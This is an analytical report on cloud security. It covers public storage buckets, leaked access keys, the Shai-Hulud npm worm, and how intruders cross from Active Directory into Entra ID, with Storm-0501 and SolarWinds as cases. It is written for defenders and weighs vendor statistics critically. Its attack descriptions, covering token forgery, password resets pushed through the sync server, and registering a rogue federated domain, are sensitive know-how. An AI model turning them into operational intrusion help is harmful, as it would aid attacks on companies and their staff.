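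According to Datadog, public access blocks covered 73% of Amazon buckets in 2023 and 79% in 2024. A block is an extra safeguard, since a bucket without one stays private until somebody grants public access. Under Datadog's definitions, a fully blocked bucket cannot count as public, so all the public buckets (1.48% of the total) must be among the 21% without a block. About 7% of the unblocked buckets were therefore public.

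The same figures suggest that the new default had a modest effect on exposure at Amazon, at least at first. Coverage rose by six percentage points, but the share of buckets that were public fell only from 1.5% to 1.48%. Most of the newly covered buckets were probably new ones that would have been private anyway. The block may still prevent someone from exposing them by mistake later, but one year of data isn't enough to tell.

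Microsoft's figures improved more, with the share of public containers falling from 5% to 2.6%, and 42% of containers were in accounts that blocked public access. Datadog credits safer defaults with much of this kind of progress. But some of the drop could come from new private containers, which lower the percentage even if nobody closes an old public one.

Tafani-Dereeper writes that adoption of public access blocks was levelling off in 2025. This is a little surprising, since each new Amazon bucket starts with a block and the share of buckets with one should keep rising. Perhaps customers turn the block off on some new buckets, or delete new buckets sooner than old ones.

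Datadog's 2026 edition reports that 47% of organizations, up from 33% in 2025, use bucket policies to restrict access, for example by network or organization. It no longer gives figures for public buckets or for blocks on public access.

### One percent of buckets, and how many companies?

A low percentage of buckets can go with a high percentage of companies. Suppose 1% of buckets are public and a company has 200 of them. If each bucket is public or private independently of the rest, the chance that all 200 are private is 0.99^200, or about 13%. The chance of at least one public bucket is therefore

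1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%.

Public buckets cluster in some companies, while others have none, because a single template or setting can affect many buckets. The same few people often create a company's buckets from the same template, so a mistake in it makes many of them public at once. An account-wide block on public access keeps all the buckets in an account private.

The same percentage of public buckets can affect very different percentages of companies. Suppose 100 companies have 200 buckets each, and 200 of the 20,000 buckets (1%) are public. If one company owns all the public buckets, 1% of companies are affected, but if each company owns two, all of them are.

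In Datadog's 2022 report, 2% of buckets were public, and 36% of organizations that used S3 had at least one public bucket. If each organization had 200 buckets and each bucket independently had a 2% chance of being public, about 98% of organizations would have had one. With 22 buckets each, about 36% would. Datadog doesn't give the number of buckets per organization, so some of the gap between 98% and 36% may come from small customers with few buckets, and some from public buckets being clustered in certain organizations. Both of Datadog's percentages describe the same exposure, but they give very different impressions when reported alone.

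### Published on purpose or by accident

Many owners make their buckets public on purpose, for example to supply pictures for a website or share a dataset. More than half of the 5.3 billion files that Continella and colleagues found in public buckets were .jpg images. El Yadmani and colleagues write that some open buckets may be decoys that researchers set up to watch for intruders.

Outsiders can't tell whether an owner meant to make a bucket public, so researchers look for files that hardly anyone would publish on purpose. Cable and colleagues compared file names with 60 patterns typical of sensitive data and found matches in 10.6% of public buckets. The matches included 683,000 database copies, 99,400 backups and 14,400 private keys. They didn't open the files, for ethical reasons, so their method would count a practice database for students as sensitive and miss a scanned passport called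 "IMG_0042.jpg".

The researchers also went through file names by hand and picked out ten clear exposures. A travel agency had exposed over 8,000 travel documents, including passports, and an identity protection company had exposed its customers' invoices. The researchers reported all ten and heard back about six, and five of the buckets stayed public.

Similarly, Tenable (2025) reports that 9% of publicly accessible cloud storage contains sensitive data and that 97% of this data is restricted or confidential. The closeness to 10.6% may be a coincidence, because the customers, years and methods differ. According to CIO Dive, the same Tenable report found that 16.7% of Amazon buckets hold sensitive data, compared with 6.5% at Google and 3.2% at Microsoft. These percentages appear to include private buckets, where sensitive data can properly be stored, so they are not rates of exposure.

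A company is much less likely to have a public bucket that holds sensitive data than to have any public bucket. If 1% of buckets are public and 9% of those hold sensitive data, then 0.09% of all buckets are both. A company with 200 buckets would have about a 16% chance of having at least one of these, compared with an 87% chance of having at least one public bucket, again assuming independence.

Owners' responses to warnings also help show which exposures were accidental. El Yadmani and colleagues searched about nine million files in formats that developers often use for settings and code, and found 215 passwords, access keys and other secrets that still worked. They reported 160 of these leaks to the owners, who fixed 95, presumably because they hadn't meant to publish the secrets. The other 65 are harder to interpret, since the warnings may never have reached anyone who could act on them.

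A bucket that is public on purpose can also expose files by accident. A company may rightly make a bucket public for its website, and an employee may later save a database backup in it. Datadog's 2024 count would leave out this bucket if it used the website feature. Tafani-Dereeper recommends keeping the bucket private and publishing files through a content delivery network, a service that keeps copies close to visitors. A company that does this for all its public files can keep public access blocked for the whole account, and an employee who wants to turn the block off will have to explain why.

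## How long do access keys stay in use, and how do they leak?

El Yadmani and colleagues found working access keys in some of the open buckets they searched. A leaked key can do lasting harm because it works until somebody revokes it, and keys tend to stay active after they are no longer needed.

Suppose a developer, Priya, creates a key so that a backup program can save files to a bucket every night. She puts the key in the program's settings. A colleague copies it into the company's build pipeline, the automated process that tests and installs new code, and someone pastes it into a chat message while fixing a fault. Two years later, Priya has left, the company uses a different backup program, and nobody remembers the key, but all three copies still work.

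### Old, unused and unrotated keys

Security reports often treat old, unused and unrotated access keys as one problem, though each needs a different remedy. A key is old if it was created long ago, unused if nobody has used it recently, and unrotated if the company has not replaced it on schedule. Rotating a key means creating a new one, moving every program to it and revoking the original. Tenable (2024) describes rotating keys every three months as good practice.

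Priya's key was old and unrotated, but while the nightly backups used it, the company would have had to find every copy before revoking it. A key made four months ago for a one-day trial is newer and also unrotated, but the company can delete it because nothing uses it. Datadog reported that in 2024, 60% of AWS users had an active key more than a year old, and over half of those users had credentials that had gone unused for more than 90 days. About three in ten users therefore had a key that was probably safe to delete.

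### Keys more than three years old

Datadog's 2026 report, with data from September, shows old keys becoming more common at two of the three big providers. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of identities with a key over three years old rose from 20% to 30% among AWS users and from about 17% to 29% among Google's service accounts, which are identities for programs. Among applications registered in Entra ID, the share peaked at about 17% in 2024 and then fell to about 13%.

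These percentages cover only identities with at least one active key. If Datadog also counted users without keys, a company could lower its percentage by adding more of them, without making any existing key safer. For AWS users with several active keys, Datadog uses the age of the oldest, which makes sense because creating a new key doesn't protect an old one that has been forgotten.

But under this definition, the percentage can rise while the number of old keys falls. Suppose 1,000 users have keys, and 200 of them have one over three years old. Their companies move 400 users with newer keys to roles and delete the keys of 20 users with old ones. Now 180 of the 580 users who still have keys have an old one, so the share has risen from 20% to 31%.

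Some of the real rise probably has this cause, but it's hard to tell how much because Datadog doesn't publish the number of users with keys. In 63% of organizations, staff now sign in to AWS's web console only through a central company login, up from 55% in 2024, which suggests that companies need fewer permanent users. The share of AWS users whose oldest key is over a year old has also barely moved, from 60% in 2024 to 59% in Datadog (2025), and the 2026 figures imply 57%. Keys that last a year seem to stay for a long time.

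The opposite effect may make Microsoft look better than it should. About 66% of the Entra applications with keys have one from the past year, compared with 43% of AWS users. Regular rotation would produce that pattern, but so would many new applications with new keys.

### From 84% to 65% of organizations

Tenable's figures use a different measure and seem to show an improvement. In 2024, Tenable reported that 84.2% of organizations had "unused or longstanding access keys" with excessive permissions that it rated critical or high. Tenable (2026) reported that 65% had "unused or unrotated keys" belonging to identities with critical or high excessive permissions. The change from "longstanding" to "unrotated" probably doesn't matter, since a chart in the 2024 report also uses "unrotated".

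Tenable's press release describes the 65% as the share of organizations with unused or unrotated credentials, omitting the condition about permissions. A reader could conclude that the other 35% have no such credentials, when they may have many with modest permissions. According to the press release, 17% of the credentials are tied to critical administrative privileges.

Cloud Security Alliance's *The State of Cloud and AI Security in 2026* (2026) treats the fall as a sign of growing maturity. It may be, but the dates call for caution, because Tenable scanned its customers' accounts from January to June 2024 for the earlier figure and from April to October 2025 for the later one. A company can also drop out of the count by reducing a key's permissions, so the fall doesn't show that companies deleted their neglected keys, which is one reason Tenable's and Datadog's trends can both be right.

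The sample may also be small. The 2024 report refers to "millions" of cloud resources but doesn't give the number of organizations that own them. Its chart on a different risk shows 38.18%, 27.27% and 14.55%, which match 21, 15 and 8 out of 55, though a much larger sample could produce the same percentages. If each of the access-key figures came from about 55 organizations, the margin of error on the 19-point fall would be about ±16 points.

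Tenable counts an organization if it has even one bad key, so the share of users with such a key is much lower than the share of organizations. In 2024, 16% of AWS users had an unused key with critical or high excessive permissions, and 12% had an unrotated one. For Google's service accounts, the figures were 12% for unused keys and 16% for unrotated ones.

### Where the copies end up

GitGuardian, a company that sells software for finding secrets in code, scans public changes to projects on GitHub. Its *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28.65 million new secrets in 2025, up 34% from 2024. The total includes passwords and keys for every kind of service, not just cloud access keys. The number of code changes grew faster, by 43%, so developers leaked about 6% fewer secrets per change than in 2024.

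GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of internal repositories (stores of code that only a company's staff can open), compared with 5.6% of public ones. It thinks developers are less careful when they believe no outsider is looking. That is plausible, but company repositories may also be larger and connect to more services than the average hobby project on GitHub.

A scan of the code would not find the copy of Priya's key in the chat. Of the leaks inside companies that GitGuardian recorded in 2025, 28% were only in tools such as Slack, Jira and Confluence, and 4% were in both code and those tools. Keys also end up in the settings of running programs. Tenable reported in 2025 that 54% of organizations had put at least one secret directly into the settings of an AWS service for running containers, which are programs packaged with everything they need to run.

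The packages themselves, called images, can contain keys too. GitGuardian found thousands of companies' own code servers and image stores open to the internet. Of the cloud credentials in the images, 60% still worked, compared with 47% of those on the code servers. Some owners later closed public access without revoking the credentials, which would not have stopped anyone who already had a copy.

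GitGuardian also keeps retesting a set of leaked secrets that it confirmed as working in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and over 64% in January 2026, so fewer than one in ten of those working in January 2025 stopped working over the next year. In its headline, GitGuardian describes the 64% as a share of secrets "leaked in 2022", which is too broad because the set excludes any secret whose owner revoked it before the first test. The share for all secrets leaked in 2022 must be lower.

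GitGuardian points out that companies copy keys into several repositories, build them into images and share them with suppliers. Revoking a key may therefore break programs that nobody knew depended on it. Many teams leave keys active for much the same reason that administrators leave old roles alone.

### Malware that collects keys

Since September 2025, attackers have collected keys in bulk with malware called Shai-Hulud. It spreads through npm, a public library of JavaScript packages that developers build into their own programs:

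1. An attacker adds the malware to a new version of a popular package.
2. A developer's computer or a build pipeline installs the new version, and the malware runs during installation.
3. The malware searches the machine for secrets and uploads them to GitHub.
4. If it finds a credential for publishing packages, it adds itself to the packages that the victim maintains, and the process starts again.

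GitGuardian examined 20,649 repositories of stolen data from the wave of 24 November 2025. The malware's lists contained 339,000 different strings, many of them false alarms. After filtering these and searching the rest of the data, GitGuardian found 33,185 secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked. GitGuardian first estimated that 20% of the infected machines were GitHub's build machines. The 2026 report gives 59%, but for build machines of every kind. Build machines are a good target because they often hold credentials that allow changes to a company's live systems.

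Cloud keys were a small part of what the malware stole. According to IT Voice, the security company Check Point found 373 AWS credentials, 300 for Google Cloud and 115 for Azure in about 20,000 of the repositories, with many duplicates among the entries. The malware had a component for collecting cloud secrets, but its output file was almost always empty, so most of the cloud credentials probably came from ordinary settings and files, where a simple search could find them.

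The Hacker News (2026), in *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations*, reports that an August 2026 variant of the Shai-Hulud worm searches 469 places for credentials, up from 189, including the settings of AI tools. That wave affected over 1,300 package versions with a combined two billion monthly downloads, according to *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, 2026). Download counts don't measure how many machines the malware infected. The malware was still circulating in October, when it turned up in another package, according to *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (The Hacker News, 2026).

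Waiting briefly before installing new package versions would help, because other developers usually spot a hijacked package within hours. Datadog found that 60% of organizations run at least one package version less than a day old.

### When a stranger has the key

Attackers can act on a leaked key quickly. Datadog Security Labs describes an AWS key that leaked from a company's management account, which controls all its other AWS accounts. Within 150 minutes, attackers at five IP addresses tried to use the key. The intruders created new users with administrator permissions and set up a small program that could create more users whenever someone sent a request to its web address.

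Revoking the original key would not have removed any of this. Datadog's 2024 report describes another way to keep access, in which an intruder exchanges the key for a temporary sign-in link to the web console. The session can continue after the company disables the key. A company that discovers a leak therefore has to revoke the key, end any open sessions, and look for identities the intruder created.

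The order of these steps can matter too. In the August 2026 wave, revoking a stolen credential could trigger further damage by the malware, according to SANS Internet Storm Center, which advises companies to isolate and clean the infected machine first. The stolen credentials keep working in the meantime. Even without that complication, companies can be slow to revoke credentials. Entro Security's *Banks, Governments, Fortune 500 Tech* found that some valuable cloud and pipeline credentials from the November 2025 wave still worked more than 72 hours after the attack became public.

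### Pipelines without keys

Keyless sign-in lets a build pipeline use a cloud provider without storing an access key. GitHub gives the pipeline a signed statement naming the project it is running for, and the pipeline sends this to the cloud provider. The provider checks the signature and whether the customer has approved that project, then issues a temporary credential. If Priya's colleague had used this method, the pipeline would have had no access key to steal.

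Datadog's 2026 report shows how organizations that use GitHub's pipeline service sign in to each cloud:

| Cloud | Keyless only | Both | Long-lived keys only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 54% | 22% | 24% |
| Google Cloud | 22% | 13% | 65% |
| Azure | 5% | 52% | 43% |

The "keyless only" share on AWS was 37% in 2024 and 45% in 2025. Companies in the middle column use both methods, so they still have keys that malware can steal. Counting them, 46% of organizations on AWS still have keys in their GitHub pipelines, as do 78% on Google Cloud and 95% on Azure. Datadog identified pipelines by GitHub's own internet addresses, so it would miss those that a company runs on its own machines.

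Keyless sign-in also doesn't protect a pipeline while malware is running inside it. Datadog Security Labs found that the November 2025 version of Shai-Hulud searches for stored keys and also requests temporary credentials from the metadata service. An intruder can use those credentials until they expire.

### New keys for AI services

Some companies are creating new keys for AI models, even as others remove keys from their pipelines. More than one in five organizations in Datadog's 2026 report use AI models through a cloud provider. Programs can access these models with a role and temporary credentials, as with any other cloud service, but the providers also offer long-lived keys that are quicker to set up.

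Nearly half of the organizations that use Google's Gemini models have long-lived Gemini keys, compared with 17% for the equivalent Amazon Bedrock keys. Microsoft creates such keys automatically with each new resource in Foundry, its AI service, and 97% of organizations leave them enabled. The 97% includes organizations that don't use the keys, so it isn't comparable with the other two figures. Thieves want these keys because they can resell access to the models and leave the owner with the bill.

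GitGuardian counted 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in public code in 2025, up 81% from 2024. It also found 24,008 secrets in settings files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to other software. It confirmed that 2,117 of these (8.8%) worked. Some official setup guides tell users to put keys directly into these files, which can lead to leaks.

AI coding tools may leak secrets too. GitGuardian reports that code changes made with Anthropic's Claude Code leaked secrets at about twice the usual rate in 2025. For much of the year those changes were also about twice as long, so the rate per line may have been normal. By December the rate had fallen to 13 secrets per 1,000 changes, about the same as for people working without the tool.

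### Rules that reject a valid key

A data perimeter is a set of rules that makes the cloud refuse a valid credential if the request comes from an unapproved network or account. If the bucket with Priya's backups denied every request from outside the company's network, somebody who found her key in an old chat message and tried it at home would get an error.

Datadog reports that 55% of organizations on AWS had data perimeters in 2026, up from 40% in 2025. But it counts an organization if even one of its relevant policies has a condition about the network, account or organization a request comes from, so one rule on one bucket is enough. That rule might allow requests from the office without explicitly denying requests from elsewhere, in which case a thief with a stolen key could still get in from anywhere if the key owner's own policy allows it.

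Most of these perimeters are attached to individual buckets. A rule on the backup bucket won't stop a stolen key from starting machines or creating users if the key has permission to do so. To prevent that, a company needs perimeter rules that cover all its accounts. Only 2.3% of organizations have such rules for their identities, up from 0.7% in 2025, and 0.4% have them for their resources.

A network rule also blocks a stolen key only when the thief uses it from outside the approved networks. This is often the case with Shai-Hulud, which uploads the keys it finds for someone to use later. But according to Datadog, one variant contains code that uses AWS's control plane to run commands on a victim's cloud machines. If the malware sends those commands from an infected build machine on an approved network, the rule will let them through.

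## How do on-premises directories connect to the cloud, and how do intruders cross between them?

If a company has hybrid identity, a machine on its own network can change employees' cloud accounts or authenticate the people who use them. An intruder who is already inside the network and takes control of that machine can often sign in to the cloud as an employee without needing a leaked cloud key.

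Which machine this is depends on how the company has linked Active Directory to Entra ID. Suppose an accountant, Daniel, uses one password for his office computer and his email in Microsoft 365, Microsoft's online office suite. The company keeps his account in Active Directory, but he signs in to his email through Entra ID, which needs a way to check his password. Microsoft's guide to sign-in methods describes three ways to do this.

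### Three ways to check Daniel's password

The simplest method is password hash synchronization. A hash is the result of a calculation that is easy to do but impractical to reverse, so a directory can check a password without storing it. A program called Entra Connect Sync, usually running on one of the company's own servers, copies password hashes from Active Directory to Entra ID every two minutes. Entra ID then checks Daniel's password without contacting the company's servers.

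The sync server needs one account in Active Directory and another in the cloud. Microsoft's *Storm-0501 ransomware attacks expanding to hybrid cloud environments* (2024) explains that the local account can copy the contents of Active Directory and change users, groups and passwords. An intruder with the cloud account may be able to set a new cloud password for any employee whose account is synchronized. The sync software encrypts the stored credentials for both accounts, but an intruder with enough control of the server can decrypt them. An intruder who controls Active Directory doesn't need either sync account, because they can reset an employee's password there and wait a few minutes for the server to copy the new one to the cloud.

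In pass-through authentication, Entra ID sends the password to an agent, a small program on a company server, which checks it against Active Directory. Microsoft recommends running three agents so that sign-ins continue if one fails. Entra ID relies on the agent's result, so an intruder who takes over an agent's server could make the agent approve a wrong password. The intruder could also collect real passwords as employees sign in. If the company requires a second factor, such as a code from a phone, Entra ID still prompts for it.

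In federation, Entra ID sends Daniel to the company's own sign-in server, which often runs a Microsoft product called Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS). That server, rather than Entra ID, checks his password and issues a token, which is a signed statement of who he is. The server can also confirm that he has passed a second check.

The sign-in server signs statements with a private key, sk, and Entra ID checks them with the matching public key, pk. If m is the statement "this is Daniel", the server computes a signature s = Sign(sk, m), and Entra ID accepts the statement if Verify(pk, m, s) is true. This check doesn't test whether Daniel typed a password, so anyone with a copy of sk can sign a statement naming any employee, and Entra ID will accept it.

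| Link | What checks the password | What the intruder takes over | What the intruder can then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password hash synchronization | Entra ID | Sync server or Active Directory | Change synchronized users' cloud passwords |
| Pass-through authentication | Active Directory, through an agent | Agent's server or Active Directory | Approve wrong passwords, collect real ones |
| Federation | The company's sign-in server | The server's signing key | Sign in as any federated user, often without a second factor |

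All three arrangements need a server for Entra Connect, because it also creates the employees' cloud accounts. A company that chooses pass-through authentication or federation therefore has to protect other servers in addition to that one.

With password hash synchronization, a former employee may still be able to sign in to the cloud for up to 30 minutes after an administrator disables their account in Active Directory, whereas the other two methods refuse the next sign-in. Entra Connect also doesn't sync account lockouts or password expiry, so a user whose account is locked or whose password has expired in Active Directory could keep signing in to the cloud.

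### Forged tokens in the SolarWinds campaign

In 2020, investigators discovered that intruders had hidden malicious code in Orion, network-management software made by SolarWinds. The US National Security Agency advisory *Detecting Abuse of Authentication Mechanisms* (2020) cites public reports that this code gave the intruders a way into some on-premises networks and from there into the cloud.

The advisory describes intruders who stole signing keys from organizations' sign-in systems and used them to impersonate legitimate users. The longer version that Schneier quotes in *NSA on Authentication Hacks (Related to SolarWinds Breach)* adds that they were often after the organization's email. Splunk's *A Golden SAML Journey* explains that a second factor didn't help because the sign-in server normally checks it, and an intruder who forges a token never contacts that server. The forged token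 doesn't depend on Daniel's password, so the company has to replace the signing key rather than reset the password.

Some intruders had enough permissions to create their own keys, new service principals (cloud identities for applications), or even a fake sign-in system, so they didn't need to steal a key. Earlier that December, the NSA had reported that intruders were forging tokens by exploiting a flaw in two VMware sign-in products, so the technique wasn't confined to Microsoft's software or to SolarWinds customers.

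NSA says that none of this reveals a flaw in the design of federation, because the cloud's security depends on the local components that the customer has configured it to trust. That is correct, since Entra ID checks the signature as intended. But this dependence also means that a company can configure its cloud account perfectly and still lose control of it if an intruder compromises an on-premises server.

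### Storm-0501 in 2024

Storm-0501 is Microsoft's name for a criminal group that extorts money from its victims. It attacked US school districts with ransomware in 2021 and later moved on to hospitals. In 2024, Microsoft described a campaign by the group against several US sectors, including government, manufacturing, transportation and law enforcement.

The group got into company networks by exploiting known flaws in unpatched servers. In earlier attacks it had also used access that other criminals had obtained. Once inside, it collected credentials from one machine after another until it controlled a Domain Administrator account, the most powerful kind in an Active Directory domain. A cyber range with Active Directory but no cloud directory could reproduce the attack only up to this point.

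Microsoft describes two ways the group crossed to the cloud. In the first, it searched for sync servers and extracted the credentials of both sync accounts. The second was possible because at least one of the Domain Administrators whose accounts it controlled also had a Global Administrator account in Entra ID with no second factor. Microsoft's software did not synchronize the passwords of the two accounts, but the group could still get the cloud password if the owner had used the same one for both accounts or had saved it in a browser on a machine the group controlled.

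Once Storm-0501 had a Global Administrator account, it added a federated domain to the cloud directory so that it could return later. This made Entra ID trust a signing certificate that the group had created. The SolarWinds intruders had stolen a company's private key, but Storm-0501 made its own key pair, so the victim didn't need to have used federation before.

The group could then forge a token for almost any user and sign in as that user without the second factor. Entra ID matches such a token to a user through an identifier in the user's record. Synchronization fills in this identifier automatically for employees like Daniel, and an administrator can add it to other accounts. Even if a company discovered the break-in and reset every password, the group could still get back in. In some cases the group later encrypted the victim's local machines with ransomware, while in others it only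 kept this access.

### One company, two cloud directories

Microsoft's *Storm-0501's evolving techniques lead to cloud-based ransomware* (2025) describes Storm-0501's intrusion into a large company with several subsidiaries. Each subsidiary had its own Active Directory domain, and the domains trusted one another. The company also had several Entra ID directories. It had installed Microsoft's attack-detection software on only some of its machines, and the group checked for that software before acting.

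The group took over a sync server that lacked the software and used the server's cloud account to map the users, roles and resources in one Entra ID directory. It then tried to sign in as several powerful users, apparently with valid passwords, but the company's second-factor requirement or other sign-in rules blocked each attempt.

The group moved through the local network to a second sync server, which served a different Entra ID directory, and mapped that one too. This time it found a Global Administrator account that belonged to no person, was synchronized with Active Directory and had no second factor registered. It got in as follows:

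1. It reset the account's password in Active Directory, and the sync server copied the new password to Entra ID.
2. It signed in with that password. Entra ID invited the user to register a second factor, so the group registered one of its own.
3. To open Azure's web console, it also had to use a device registered in both directories. It tried from several company machines, failing each time, until it reached a server that qualified.

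The same intruders attacked both directories with the same degree of control over a local network. In the first, the sign-in rules kept them out of the powerful accounts. In the second, the rule about devices only delayed them, because they already had plenty of company machines to try. The outcomes differed mostly because one account there lacked a second factor. This is a single case, though, and Microsoft sells the detection software that it emphasizes was missing.

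Microsoft wrote in 2024 that the sync service doesn't copy passwords for administrators' accounts. That is hard to reconcile with its account of the 2025 case, in which the sync server copied a Global Administrator's password. A company would be unwise to rely on the 2024 statement.

After that, the group needed only one operation to extend its privileges from Entra ID to the company's Azure resources. It made itself an owner of all the storage, machines and backups it could reach. It opened private storage to the internet, took the storage access keys and copied the data to its own systems. Customers often create these weaknesses by mistake, but here an intruder created or exploited them on purpose, so a scan of the company's storage a day earlier might have found nothing wrong.

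The group then tried to delete everything, including the backups. Some deletions failed because the company had locked resources or had made stored files impossible to overwrite or delete. The group used its owner permissions to remove many of these protections and continued deleting. Where it could not remove them, it encrypted the files with a new key and then deleted the key, but Azure lets customers recover a deleted key for 90 days by default. The group sent its ransom demand through Microsoft Teams from an employee's account.

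### An email server that shared a cloud identity

The cloud may also trust local systems other than the directory, such as email servers. Many organizations ran their email on Exchange Server, a Microsoft product installed on their own machines, before moving some or all of it to Exchange Online, the cloud version. In a hybrid arrangement, the two work together. NHS Digital's *Microsoft Releases Security Advisory for Vulnerability CVE-2025-53786 in Exchange Hybrid Deployments* explains that they shared one service principal. An intruder who controlled the local server could therefore use that identity, which Exchange Online already trusted, to act in the cloud.

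The flaw, CVE-2025-53786, let an intruder extend an already serious break-in. The intruder could use it only after becoming an administrator of the local Exchange server, so it offered no way into a company from outside.

Decipher's *CISA, Microsoft Warn of Exchange CVE-2025-53786 Risk* (2025) reports that Microsoft released an update on 18 April 2025 to make hybrid Exchange systems safer, but the flaw did not receive its CVE number until August. An administrator who saw the April notice could reasonably have treated the update as an optional improvement.

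The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) left no such choice to the civilian federal agencies it oversees. CISA's *ED 25-02*, an emergency directive of Thursday 7 August, gave them until the following Monday morning. They had to:

- list their Exchange servers and disconnect any that were too old for the April update;
- install the update on the rest;
- replace the shared service principal with one used only for the hybrid connection;
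- delete the old credentials from the shared service principal.

The update only made the separate identity available, and an administrator still had to switch to it. CISA also required the last step of any agency that had ever run a hybrid Exchange system, since one that stopped years earlier could have left a working credential behind. The case is hard to classify as either a software flaw or a misconfiguration, because it has a catalogue number and a patch, but a fully patched organization could still be exposed through its settings.

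CISA knew of no attacks using the flaw when it issued the directive, and NHS Digital reported none. However, a researcher had demonstrated the method at a security conference, and Microsoft expected attacks to follow. The US government took the link between local and cloud systems seriously enough to set a four-day deadline, but the deadline isn't evidence that intruders were using this flaw.

### From the cloud back to the office

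Storm-0501's attacks started in the local network and moved to the cloud. On-premises systems can also trust the cloud. *CISA Issues Emergency Directive Warning Of Hybrid Microsoft Exchange Vulnerability* (Witts, 2025) quotes CISA's warning that a flaw in hybrid Microsoft Exchange deployments could lead to "total domain compromise" of both the cloud and the on-premises side.

One route exists when a company runs its sync server on a virtual machine in Azure, which Microsoft allows. An intruder who gains owner rights over the company's Azure resources controls that machine and, through it, the local sync account, which can copy and change Active Directory. Companies that run any of their Active Directory servers in Azure face the same risk.

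Intruders can also cross through features that companies turn on for good reasons. Password writeback lets employees reset forgotten passwords in the cloud and copies the new ones to Active Directory, so an intruder with enough cloud permissions can change an employee's password in both places. Many companies manage their office computers from a Microsoft cloud service that can install software on them, so anyone with administrator access to that service can run programs on machines behind the company's firewall.

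An intruder in the cloud can harm a company's on-premises systems without crossing into them. In the 2025 attack, Storm-0501 searched Azure for the stores that held backups of both the company's on-premises and cloud machines. Losing those backups makes it harder for a company to rebuild its local network after an attack there.

### How often do intruders use the link?

The best-known figure is from Microsoft's annual Digital Defense Report (2025), which says that over 40% of ransomware attacks involve "hybrid components", up from less than 5% two years earlier. Microsoft doesn't define the phrase where it gives the figure. It could mean that the intruders crossed from Active Directory to Entra ID, as Storm-0501 did, or just that an attack affected systems both on premises and in the cloud. An attack might count if an intruder encrypted a company's servers and then used a stolen password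 to delete its cloud backups, even without using the link between the directories.

A Microsoft brochure gives a 35% increase since 2023 in ransomware attacks with both on-premises and cloud components, which seems very different from a rise from under 5% of attacks to over 40%. The brochure most likely means 35 percentage points, the difference between 5% and 40%. The share of attacks that were hybrid rose more than eightfold, so if their number grew by only 35%, the total number of ransomware attacks must have fallen by more than 80%. Microsoft's report describes no such fall, and says that attacks reaching the encryption stage were still increasing, by 7% in the latest year.

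Even if the 40% figure is accurate, it is hard to interpret without knowing how many organizations have hybrid identity. The share of hybrid attacks could have risen because intruders learned to cross between systems, because more victims now have both kinds of system, or because investigators began looking for cloud activity they used to miss. The Storm-0501 cases make the first explanation plausible, but they can't show how much of the rise it accounts for. The next edition of the report, Microsoft (2026), covers July 2025 to June 2026. It describes threats increasingly moving through trusted connections between identities, suppliers and cloud platforms, which is consistent with the same pattern but doesn't measure it.

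There is even less evidence on how common these weaknesses are. Datadog and Tenable publish yearly figures on old keys and excess permissions, but comparable public figures for hybrid identity are hard to find. The most useful figure would be the share of organizations that have a synchronized Global Administrator account without a second factor, since Storm-0501 needed such an account in 2025. Microsoft runs every Entra ID directory, so it is in a good position to count these organizations.

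### What the defenses cost

Microsoft advises companies to create their Global Administrator accounts in Entra ID, with no connection to Active Directory. This would have blocked the route that Storm-0501 took in 2025, because resetting a password in the local directory would not have changed the cloud account's password. The drawback is mostly inconvenience, since each administrator has a second account to maintain, with its own password, second factor and mail forwarding. When an administrator leaves, somebody has to remember to disable the cloud account separately, because disabling the Active Directory account no longer does so.

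Separate accounts would not have been enough in 2024, because the group could obtain the cloud password even though it was already separate. Microsoft therefore also tells companies to register a second factor for every powerful account, so that an intruder can't be the first to register one. This is harder for accounts used by programs, since nobody is there to approve a prompt on a phone. In May 2025, Microsoft released a version of its sync software that can sign in as an application instead of using the sync server's own cloud account.

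The sync server needs as much protection as the directory it copies. Microsoft recommends that only Domain Administrators or a similarly small group manage it, and that its secrets be stored with a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that makes them hard to extract. It also recommends accepting sign-ins by the cloud sync account only from known addresses. Microsoft (2026) lists tiered administration among the best safeguards. Under this practice, administrators keep separate accounts for the most sensitive systems and don't use them on ordinary computers, where an intruder might steal the credentials. Tiered administration slows everyday work, and small companies may not have enough staff to do it properly.

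These measures make it harder to reach the sync server or steal secrets from it, but they do less against an intruder who already controls Active Directory. That intruder can reset a password and let the server copy it to the cloud as usual, without stealing any secrets. A rule that only allows access from approved addresses doesn't help if the intruder works from the sync server, whose address is approved. Microsoft had also reduced the permissions of the cloud sync account by September 2024, but in the attack it described a year later, Storm-0501 still used such accounts to map the victim's cloud directories.

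Companies that use federation can switch to password hash synchronization and retire their local sign-in servers. Microsoft's *Single sign-on with hybrid deployments* strongly recommends hash synchronization unless a company has a specific need for federation. Microsoft gave similar advice when Entra ID was called Azure Active Directory. The switch removes the kind of signing key that the SolarWinds intruders stole. It also removes at least four servers in a typical AD FS installation, two for sign-ins and two that relay requests from the internet.

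Hash synchronization can also help a company recover from ransomware. Microsoft reports that organizations that had already set it up switched to it when ransomware disabled their local servers, and were back online within hours. The others took weeks to restore their local identity systems, and their employees couldn't sign in to cloud applications until then.

The move takes planning and testing and may interrupt sign-ins, although a company can move its employees in stages. Some companies would lose features they depend on, such as another supplier's second-factor product that works only through federation. A company that needs to restrict sign-ins to working hours or lock people out immediately would have to use pass-through authentication and keep the software agents it relies on running and protected.

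CISA recommends disconnecting the "Last Exchange Server", the Exchange server that often remains after an organization has moved its email to the cloud. The organization no longer uses it for mailboxes and may pay little attention to it, but it can still hold credentials that the cloud trusts.

An intruder with a Global Administrator account can add a new federated domain, as Storm-0501 did, even after a company has retired its sign-in servers. Microsoft suggests checking the logs for changes to federation settings and confirming that each one was intended. Any such change should be suspicious in a company that no longer uses federation.

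## How many cloud break-ins start with an identity or storage mistake?

The Storm-0501 cases show that one badly protected account can give intruders control of a company's cloud, but a few cases can't show how often this happens. The most quoted figures come from Google. They differ, but both can be right because they describe different groups of victims. In one group, identity problems were behind 83% of cloud break-ins, while in the other, software flaws were the most common way in, at 44.5%.

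### Common, present or to blame

Unit 42's finding that 99% of cloud identities have unused permissions measures how common this weakness is. If almost every company has over-privileged identities, so does almost every company that suffers a break-in, whether or not the intruder used them. An investigator who finds one in a victim's account therefore learns very little about the cause.

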